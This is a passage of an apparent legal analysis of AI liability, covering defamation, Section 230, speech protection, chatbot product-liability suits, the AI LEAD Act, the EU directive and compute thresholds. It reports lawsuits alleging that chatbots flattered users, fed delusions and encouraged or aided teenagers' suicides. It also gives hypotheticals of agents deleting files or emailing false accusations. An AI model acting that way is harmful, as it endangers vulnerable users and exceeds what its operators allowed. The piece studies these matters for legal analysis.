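Even a plaintiff who can prove fault may face a defense under Section 230, which protects online services from liability only for "information provided by another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. It therefore protects a newspaper's website from liability for readers' comments but not for the newspaper's own articles.

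A company seeking Section 230 protection for a model could argue that the model only recombines what other people wrote, at a user's request. Older cases give this argument some support. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's automated excerpt from a legal document placed a man's name right after words from another case about indecency with a child. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because someone else had written the words and Google had only shortened the text.

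The best reply to the argument for immunity is that the model often adds the damaging part itself. Nobody had written that Walters embezzled money. Keene alleges that Google cited Wikipedia as the source for his life sentence, although the Wikipedia article did not mention one. In such cases there is no other content provider to sue. The Munich court similarly found that the publishers had no claim against the linked websites. During a 2023 Supreme Court argument about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content, and so would not be protected. His remark is not binding, but it follows the statute's wording more closely than the argument for immunity does.

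Some AI answers would still be protected under this reasoning. If a summary accurately quotes a false accusation from a news site and names the site, the company has a good argument that the information came from someone else. Paraphrases that drop a qualification or merge two people with the same name fall between that quotation and the model's invented accusation that Walters embezzled money. Courts will probably have to ask, sentence by sentence, whether the model added the defamatory part. The Georgia court did not decide this issue, because Walters lost on other grounds.

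Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that companies should be held to the same standard when they use AI as when they hire people. A company that paid human writers to produce search summaries would be liable for their mistakes, and it should not escape liability by replacing them with software. This is a persuasive account of who should be liable, but it does not settle whether liability should depend on fault, since a newspaper may owe nothing when a careful reporter makes an honest mistake.

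### Whether output is protected speech

A company can also defend itself under the First Amendment. That defense is hard to combine with one under Section 230, because the company would be treating the words as its own for the First Amendment and as someone else's for Section 230. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, offers a theory that mostly avoids this conflict. The paper accepts that a model has no rights, but argues that its output deserves protection because of the rights of the people involved, above all its users.

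The argument about users has two parts. People have a right to receive information and ideas, so a government that stops a chatbot from discussing a subject restricts what its users can learn. People also use chatbots to write, so restricting the chatbot restricts their own speech. The argument about developers is that they choose which kinds of answers to encourage and which to suppress, somewhat as an editor does.

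Peter Salib rejects all of this in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that when a model produces a sentence, no human is communicating. A developer doesn't know what the model will tell a particular user and may disagree with it. The user's prompt is speech, but the reply becomes the user's speech only if the user adopts it, for instance by publishing it. Salib's main concern is safety, because if output has full protection, a law against giving out instructions for a biological weapon might have to survive strict scrutiny.

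The two sides disagree most about listeners' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, which suggests that listeners can have a claim even if the speaker has no constitutional rights. Salib's side can reply that people wrote the propaganda, and that a right to receive speech doesn't extend to everything a person might learn from, such as a thermometer. But a chatbot's explanation of a tax bill does for its reader what a pamphlet does, and a government that banned chatbots from criticizing the bill would be suppressing ideas regardless of who counted as the author. I find the listeners' argument strong in that case, and much weaker for working attack code that a user only wants to run.

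The makers' argument is strongest when a developer deliberately trains a model to express a view, and weakest when the model invents a fact despite the developer's efforts to prevent it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned whether a platform that leaves moderation decisions to an AI is still making an expressive choice of its own. In the Garcia suit over a chatbot, a federal judge was not prepared to treat the output as speech at an early stage of the case. The Munich court took a middle position under German law. It attributed the summaries to Google but gave the opinions in them less weight because they came from an algorithm and mainly served Google's business.

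Companies could still be sued for defamation if the First Amendment protected model outputs, since defamation has long been an exception to it. The dispute over protection matters more for defamation law's fault requirement, which exists to protect speech. If Salib is right that outputs are not protected, a state could in principle drop that requirement and make developers strictly liable for false statements by their models. Courts would probably insist on the requirement if Volokh, Lemley and Henderson are right, even though no person chose the words.

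### From statements to acts

The principle that a company is responsible for its AI system applies as easily to what the system does as to what it says. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to what its chatbot told a customer, and Schneier would treat every AI agent as the legal agent of whoever deploys it. The Munich court attributed the search summaries to Google because Google introduced the system and alone controlled it. That reasoning is harder to apply to agents. Google both built and ran its summaries, but with many agents, one company trains the model, another connects it to email and bank accounts, and a customer gives it a task. Under a rule based on control, all three may be responsible.

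Defamation remedies transfer less well to the actions of agents. A court can order Google not to repeat a sentence, and a correction may repair some of the damage. A complaint after an agent has deleted a database comes too late to save the data, though it may prevent a second deletion. Defamation law also requires a false statement. Tarn's attack code is dangerous because it works, and a command to move money or copy a password is neither true nor false.

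Suppose one of Tarn's agents emails the false fraud story to the accountant's clients. The clients may never have seen a warning that the sender makes things up, so the accountant would have a better case than Walters did. If the agent instead deletes the accountant's files, defamation law does not apply. The accountant would not have to meet the special fault rules that protect speech, but would probably still have to show what Tarn should have done before the agent acted.

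## Chatbot lawsuits and product liability

Since 2024, families whose child died after months of conversation with a chatbot have mostly relied on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay when a defective product injures someone. They argue that the company designed a dangerous product and that the messages their child read resulted from that design. Defamation law does not help these families, because the chatbot may never have made a false statement about anyone.

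Earlier plaintiffs who blamed words or images for a death usually lost. American courts rejected claims that Dungeons & Dragons had caused a boy's suicide, that a video game had inspired a stabbing, and that films, games and websites had prompted a school shooting. Some judges relied on the First Amendment. Others held that the ideas in a book or a game cartridge are not a product, even if the object itself may be.

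Plaintiffs suing over social media got around these precedents. In 2023 a federal judge in California examined the platforms' features one at a time and let some of the product claims proceed, because the alleged defects were more like faults in a physical object than like ideas. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies* as applying the same reasoning to a chatbot.

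### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app, then rated for ages 12 and over, lets users exchange messages with characters played by a language model. According to his mother's complaint, the characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm", displayed the dots that signal typing, and often insisted that they were real people. Sewell mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and the conversations became romantic and sexual. He withdrew from his family and quit the school basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked one of the characters what would happen if he came home to her right away. The character urged him to do so, and moments later he shot himself.

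His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had developed an earlier chatbot model at Google, which declined to release it in 2021 on safety and fairness grounds. They left to start Character Technologies. In 2024 Google licensed the company's model in a deal worth $2.7 billion and rehired the founders.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* continue. The companies had asked the court to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling decided only whether Garcia would have a case if she could prove them.

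The companies' main defense was that users have a First Amendment right to receive what the characters write. Conway agreed that a company may assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" and left the question open for later in the case. The companies had compared the app to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining which similarities mattered. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, an account of the lawsuit by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her treatment of the issue "cursory", and scholars still dispute whether chatbot output is speech.

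To decide whether the app was a product, Conway drew on a Florida case in which the app of Lyft, the ride-hailing company, had allegedly distracted a driver before a crash. The injured person had complained about how the app worked, not about ideas it expressed. Conway divided Garcia's complaint in the same way. She treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content, and the lack of age checks, the absence of a way to report problems, the human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent material as design. The harmful conversations, she reasoned, "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore concluded that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas expressed within it.

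Google also remained in the case. Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology and tailored computing services to the app, and Conway held that this could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component and for knowingly assisting the company. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Conway refused in July 2025 to let the companies appeal early. In November 2025, Character Technologies changed the chatbot's design, barring users under 18 from open-ended chats. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury heard the evidence. Conway's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no appeals court has reviewed it, but it has been influential because it showed other plaintiffs how to write a complaint that survives the first challenge.

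### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for help with schoolwork in September 2024, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had given him instructions and offered to help with a suicide note. Four of the seven claims in the amended complaint concern product design and warnings, under both strict liability and negligence.

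The parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations. They also allege that OpenAI had once instructed its models to refuse such discussions, but in 2024 instructed them to stay in the conversation instead. If they can prove this, they can point to a specific precaution that the company had considered and could have taken, which Walters could not do in Georgia.

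OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back years. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. ThePrint reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The referrals help OpenAI on causation but may hurt it on design, because software that detected the danger that often could presumably have done more than keep referring him to help.

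After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents of teenagers in distress. A plaintiff generally can't use later safety improvements to prove negligence, because allowing this would discourage companies from making them. But California's supreme court held in 1974 that this bar doesn't apply to strict product liability. The Raines could therefore present the new controls to a jury as evidence that a safer design was feasible.

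In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other suits against OpenAI, over the Raines' opposition. The order, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also halted further challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over. The plaintiffs who requested the grouping named five features as defects:

- a persistent memory that stores intimate details
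- mannerisms that imitate human empathy
- sycophancy, meaning a tendency to agree with and flatter the user
- an insistence on prolonging conversations
- round-the-clock availability that can displace other relationships

None of these cases has a reported verdict or a reported ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. The other rulings of 2026 concern narrower points. In April federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The issue was whether the suit duplicated one in state court, though Courthouse News reports that Seeborg also accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. That same month a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. That order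 is unusual because it restricted a person's access before any further harm occurred.

State governments have added a different legal theory. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they primarily accuse the company of deception, for allegedly promising safety, especially to parents, while its products were harmful. A state suing on that basis has to examine what the company advertised and knew, so it can avoid some of the argument over whether software is a product.

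### How courts judge a design

A design defect is a flaw in the plan for a product, so it is present in every copy, unlike a mistake in making a single copy. California lets a plaintiff prove a design defect by either of two tests.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the Raines rely on this test. Their argument is easy to follow, since few parents expect a homework aid to discuss methods of suicide with their child. But California reserves the test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Jurors don't need an engineer to tell them that a car shouldn't explode at a traffic light. OpenAI could argue that nobody has comparable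 knowledge of how a language model should behave over thousands of messages.

Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Courts consider how severe and likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost with it. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states make the plaintiff prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Who bears the burden of proof matters a great deal for chatbots because the company holds nearly all the data on how its safeguards perform.

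Failure to warn is a separate claim. A product with an acceptable design can still be defective if its maker didn't disclose a danger that it knew or should have known about. The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the risks, and Conway held that this was enough at the start of the case. A warning helps less when the victim wasn't using the chatbot. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

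### A safeguard for Tarn's chatbot

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, considers a safeguard for its chatbot. Software would stop the conversation after a set number of messages about self-harm, display a crisis line and prevent the user from resuming for an hour. Tarn decides against it, and a user dies.

In this example, conversations with the chatbot contribute to 40 suicides a year without the safeguard. The safeguard would prevent some of these deaths. It would also cut off some people who were finding the conversation helpful, and a few of them would die. It costs $4 million a year to run and interrupts four million harmless conversations, by novelists, nurses, students and others, at an assumed loss of $2 to each user. A life counts as $10 million, somewhat below the figure US agencies have used for safety rules. Two experts disagree about how well the safeguard works.

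| | Plaintiff's expert | Tarn's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 10 | 3 |
| Deaths caused by interrupting | 2 | 2 |
| Value of net lives saved | $80 million | $10 million |
| Running cost | $4 million | $4 million |
| Loss to harmless users | $8 million | $8 million |
| Net benefit of the safeguard | $68 million | –$2 million |

Tarn's design without the safeguard is defective on the first estimate but not on the second. The costs are the same in both columns, so the result depends on how many deaths an interruption would prevent. Tarn could have measured at least part of this by testing the safeguard, and a company that never ran the test would be in a weak position in California, where it has the burden of proof. Jurors have to weigh the same things, though they don't fill in such a table and many would refuse to put a price on a life.

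Even if the plaintiff's expert shows that the safeguard would have prevented 10 of 40 deaths, the chance that it would have saved any particular victim is only one in four. A plaintiff usually has to show that the defect more likely than not played a substantial part in the death, so the family would need evidence about this user, such as messages in which he hesitated or said he would stop if someone intervened. Chat logs make such evidence much easier to find than it was for families who blamed a film or a game. They can also contain evidence for the defense, such as Adam Raine's statements about earlier suicidal thoughts.

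### Whether design is only content under another name

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman calls Conway's distinction between defects in an app and ideas within it "illusory". He argues that nobody can discuss what is wrong with a chatbot without discussing what it writes. He also regards design choices as part of the developer's own expression, with the same First Amendment protection as the chatbot's words. He adds that if the Constitution prevents the government from requiring a feature, such as age verification, a court can't call an app defective for lacking it.

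That example has been weaker since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites with a large share of sexual material to verify their visitors' ages. The decision doesn't cover general chatbots, but it means the government can require online age checks in some cases.

The broader objection is right about some features and wrong about others. The features can be sorted by whether the company could fix the alleged defect without deciding what the chatbot may write about. Character Technologies could check ages or remove the typing dots without restricting any idea. Tarn's safeguard is harder to defend as pure design, because the software has to recognize self-harm as the subject before it interrupts. Sycophancy lies in between, because a developer can train a model to agree less readily on every subject, but the model's agreement consists entirely of words.

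In similar cases about printed works, several courts held the publishers of aviation charts liable under product law for errors that led pilots to crash. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to extend this liability to the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after readers were poisoned. The court compared a chart to a compass, because people use both as tools for a technical result, and suggested that software might also be such a tool. A chatbot resembles a chart when it calculates a dose of medicine, but it is more like a book when it discusses whether life is worth living.

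One of the suits filed in October 2026 concerns 15-year-old Mathias Habib. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents his family, says that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations which persuaded him that life was suffering and death was freedom. Such claims could be difficult to decide, because library books argue the same thing and no court would call them defective. The family's better argument is that ChatGPT, unlike a book, replied to Mathias himself for three months, and that OpenAI, they say, designed it to hold his attention.

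Plaintiffs could also accept Goldman's premise and argue that the words themselves are unprotected. In 2014 Minnesota's supreme court struck down a ban on encouraging suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it, even where the assistance consisted of words directed at a specific person. Instructions given to a user who has announced his plans fit the ban on assisting much better than a gloomy conversation does. The lawyers in the California cases have left room for this argument by alleging manslaughter and deliberate aid to suicide in the October suits, alongside the design claims.

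### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would settle the dispute over whether AI is a product by declaring that it is. The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* defines an AI system broadly enough to include software that makes or facilitates "predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions". If parents can sue over a defective toy car, Hawley asks in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, "Why should AI be treated any differently?"

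A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable care in design, failed to give adequate warnings, broke an express promise about the product, or, under strict liability, sold a system that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, a deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A school that licensed Tarn's chatbot would therefore usually not be liable if it left the chatbot unchanged, but it might be if it removed the self-harm safeguards.

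The bill would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court within four years. It would also limit the liability waivers in companies' terms of use. It would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg objects in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that people could sue over harm that occurred before the bill became law, which raises concerns about fairness and due process. Goldman's criticism of the *Garcia* ruling on Google also suggests that if companies that supply a model to others are liable for whatever those others build, they may stop supplying it and offer only their own products. The bill's rule on deployers who modify a system partly addresses this concern, but a model maker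 could still be sued when a customer's app exposes a flaw in the original model.

The bill also can't settle the constitutional question. Congress can define software as a product, but if a court holds that output is protected speech, a federal claim over that output faces the same First Amendment defense as a state one. The bill has not advanced since the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, and in August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

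### The European Union's revised directive

The European Union has already enacted what Durbin and Hawley propose. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity.

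Liability is strict. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider foreseeable uses, the needs of the product's intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer remains liable for defects later caused by updates it controls or by its failure to supply a necessary security update.

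The directive does more than US law to help people who can't see inside the product. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose what it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. American plaintiffs already have broad rights of this kind, but in many European countries they are new. Courts must then presume certain facts unless the company disproves them:

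| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
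| Proof is excessively difficult because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The second row connects liability to process rules. If a safety law required Tarn to test for self-harm risks and build in safeguards, and Tarn broke that law, a family could avoid much of the dispute between the two experts. The last row would help with causation, but the family in the Tarn example would still need to raise its chance from one in four to likely.

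Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, so a user with a diagnosed disorder could claim without a physical injury. It also covers damaged property and lost data, unless they were used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination don't qualify on their own. The accountant falsely accused by Tarn's chatbot would get nothing for lost clients. If one of Tarn's agents deleted her files, she could claim for the family photographs but not for her clients' accounts.

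Europe also faces the problem of separating design from content. The directive's preamble states that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. A company could argue that a chatbot's answers are information too. The claimant would reply that the model that generates them is software, and the courts will have to decide to what extent they accept that reply.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have covered some of the excluded losses. It would have made it easier for victims to sue companies at fault for harm caused by AI, including discrimination. Victims would have gained access to evidence, and courts would have presumed that the company's fault had led to the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who suffer these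 losses still depend on national law.

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the product directive into national law. Germany's government approved a bill to do so in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, victims there would have to sue under the old law, because a directive doesn't by itself allow one private party to sue another. Judges would have to interpret the old law in line with the directive, as far as the old law's wording permits. Older chatbots also remain under the old rules at first, but a major update can count as a new product, and most developers update their chatbots often.

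## Compute thresholds in California's vetoed bill and the EU AI Act

A compute threshold can bring a developer under a law before its model produces any output, whereas claims for defamation or a defective product begin after someone has been harmed. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the resulting duties since August 2, 2026. The bill and the Act differ in how they treat models that the threshold misclassifies.

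### Estimating training compute

The case for compute thresholds rests on scaling laws. Researchers have found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall at a fairly steady rate as developers add compute and data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* notes that regulators can therefore estimate how much better a planned model will be. These estimates work for general ability, but models have also gained particular skills that nobody predicted.

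A common estimate for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. When the model processes a token, each parameter is used in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more.

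Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Llama's estimated training compute is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well below California's. A model of the same size would reach the EU's threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and California's after about 41 trillion. The Llama example only reflects 2024 practice, because developers have since put more compute into later stages of training, which the formula doesn't capture well.

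In its guidelines for model makers, the European Commission (2025) describes an estimate based on the model's architecture, like this one, and another based on hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their running time and the speed they actually reach. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the Commission's example of a small model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second, so the example implies that the chips ran at about half that speed. A regulator who knows how many chips a company rented can use this method to check the company's figure without seeing the model.

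### What SB 1047 would have required

The final bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

An earlier version, from May 2024, had no cost test. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024, however little compute it used. The Institute for Law & AI observes that the amendments reversed the purpose of the safeguard, from making sure the bill covered efficient models to making sure it didn't cover cheap ones. A state agency would have reset the compute threshold every year from 2027, but only the legislature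 could have changed the $100 million cost threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation. If the price of computing had fallen to a tenth, a training run that once cost $500 million would have cost $50 million and fallen outside the bill.

The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The developer would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. From 2026, an independent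 auditor would have examined the company's compliance every year. The company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

The bill defined critical harms as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
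- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, if the conduct would be a serious enough crime for a person
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity

California's bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. If a model repeated a published chemistry textbook, its developer would not have been responsible for what a reader did with that information.

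Most of these duties concerned process, but one was closer to a capability rule. It would have barred a developer from using or releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer's documents were perfect.

California's bill would have imposed duties on Tarn, the hypothetical developer whose agents rewrite training code at night, if the model running those agents exceeded both thresholds, even if Tarn never released it. The bill's training exemption covered only work related to training or evaluating the covered model itself. Tarn could have argued that its agents' work qualified, but they may be building the model's successor.

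The bill would have let the attorney general seek a penalty for a violation that injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, even if no catastrophe had occurred. The maximum would have been 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a developer that had spent $200 million on that compute would have faced up to $20 million and then $60 million. The attorney general could also have sued for damages or asked a court to order the developer to stop the violation.

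### Why Newsom vetoed it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill. It could create "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous. It also applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

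These objections conflict, because a lower threshold would have covered more of the small models that worried Newsom but also more harmless uses. The capability test in the May version would have answered part of the first objection, but legislators had removed it after complaints that the bill would stifle innovation. The second objection seems weaker, because SB 1047 placed its main duties on the company that trained the model. A shop that used the model to answer customers' emails would have had none of those duties.

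Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a disaster before acting and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", but he wanted them to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. A year later he signed SB 53, which combines compute thresholds with a test of company revenue.

### The EU's presumption

The AI Act began as a law about AI systems and their uses. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) traces the separate rules for general-purpose models to the arrival of ChatGPT during the negotiations. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for large-scale dangers. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites risks such as making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, or people losing control of an autonomous model.

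A model belongs to this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's text as amended in July 2026, still contains that number. The Commission can change it without new legislation when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated.

Under the EU AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that companies notify when they commit resources to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. This would let a regulator prepare before the model exists.

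The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act has a remedy for each error. A company whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines require that argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Weak results on relevant tests might therefore help a company, but a promise to sell the model only to careful customers presumably would not. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk.

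The Commission may also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, its data, its test results and how many people use it. A modest model with hundreds of millions of users could qualify, as could one that becomes much more capable when a developer combines it with other software. Under Article 52 of the Act, a company whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of all models in the category.

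### Duties and enforcement

Every maker of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document the model. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the additional duties for models with systemic risk. Their makers must test the models, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. Makers of open models are otherwise exempt from the documentation requirement, but must meet it if their model has systemic risk. Most of the affected companies have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply.

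It is unclear how much of this applies before release. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, argues that the duties begin only when a company places a model on the EU market. The Act excludes models still in research or development, which supports this reading. But the duty to notify can arise while a company is still training the model, and the duty to assess risks expressly includes risks that stem from development. If the duties began only at market placement, a company could wait until development was over to assess those risks. SB 1047 avoided this problem by stating that its duties started before training.

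Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently broke the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also demand information and access to a model, and require a company to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal talks with companies as the preferred first step.

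The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Huxiu reports that there were more than 30 recipients. On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. No fine or recall had been reported by early December. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A team of that size can probably examine a few leading models closely, but it can't search the whole market for dangerous models below the compute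 threshold.

### What the training total leaves out

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider training compute a poor trigger for regulation and think it is getting worse. Their main example is OpenAI's o1 series, whose models do better on many tasks when they have more time to reason. Neither SB 1047 nor the EU's presumption counts inference compute, which is the computing a model uses to produce an answer.

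A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^14 operations to write a thousand-token answer. If it first writes a million tokens of reasoning, the total rises about a thousandfold. The answer may be much better, but the model's training compute is still 3.8 × 10^25 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can, within limits, replace about 99% of the training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, could perform like one trained with 10^26.

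Such answers are expensive, which discourages companies from giving them to millions of chatbot users. The expense matters less to someone who needs a single working cyberattack, or to a developer that runs a few hundred agents on its own research. The threshold is therefore least reliable for some of the uses that most worry its supporters.

A second group of problems concerns what counts as training. Pretraining once took about 99% of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, later stages took 10 to 20%, and many observers expected that share to grow. It is also unclear whether a threshold should count the compute used to produce synthetic training data (text written by other models), the compute used in a training run that crashes and restarts, or the compute a model uses to go on learning after release.

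The preamble to the EU AI Act counts the compute used for pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning together if these steps are meant to improve the model before deployment. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible as a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the EU's main threshold for training an entire model.

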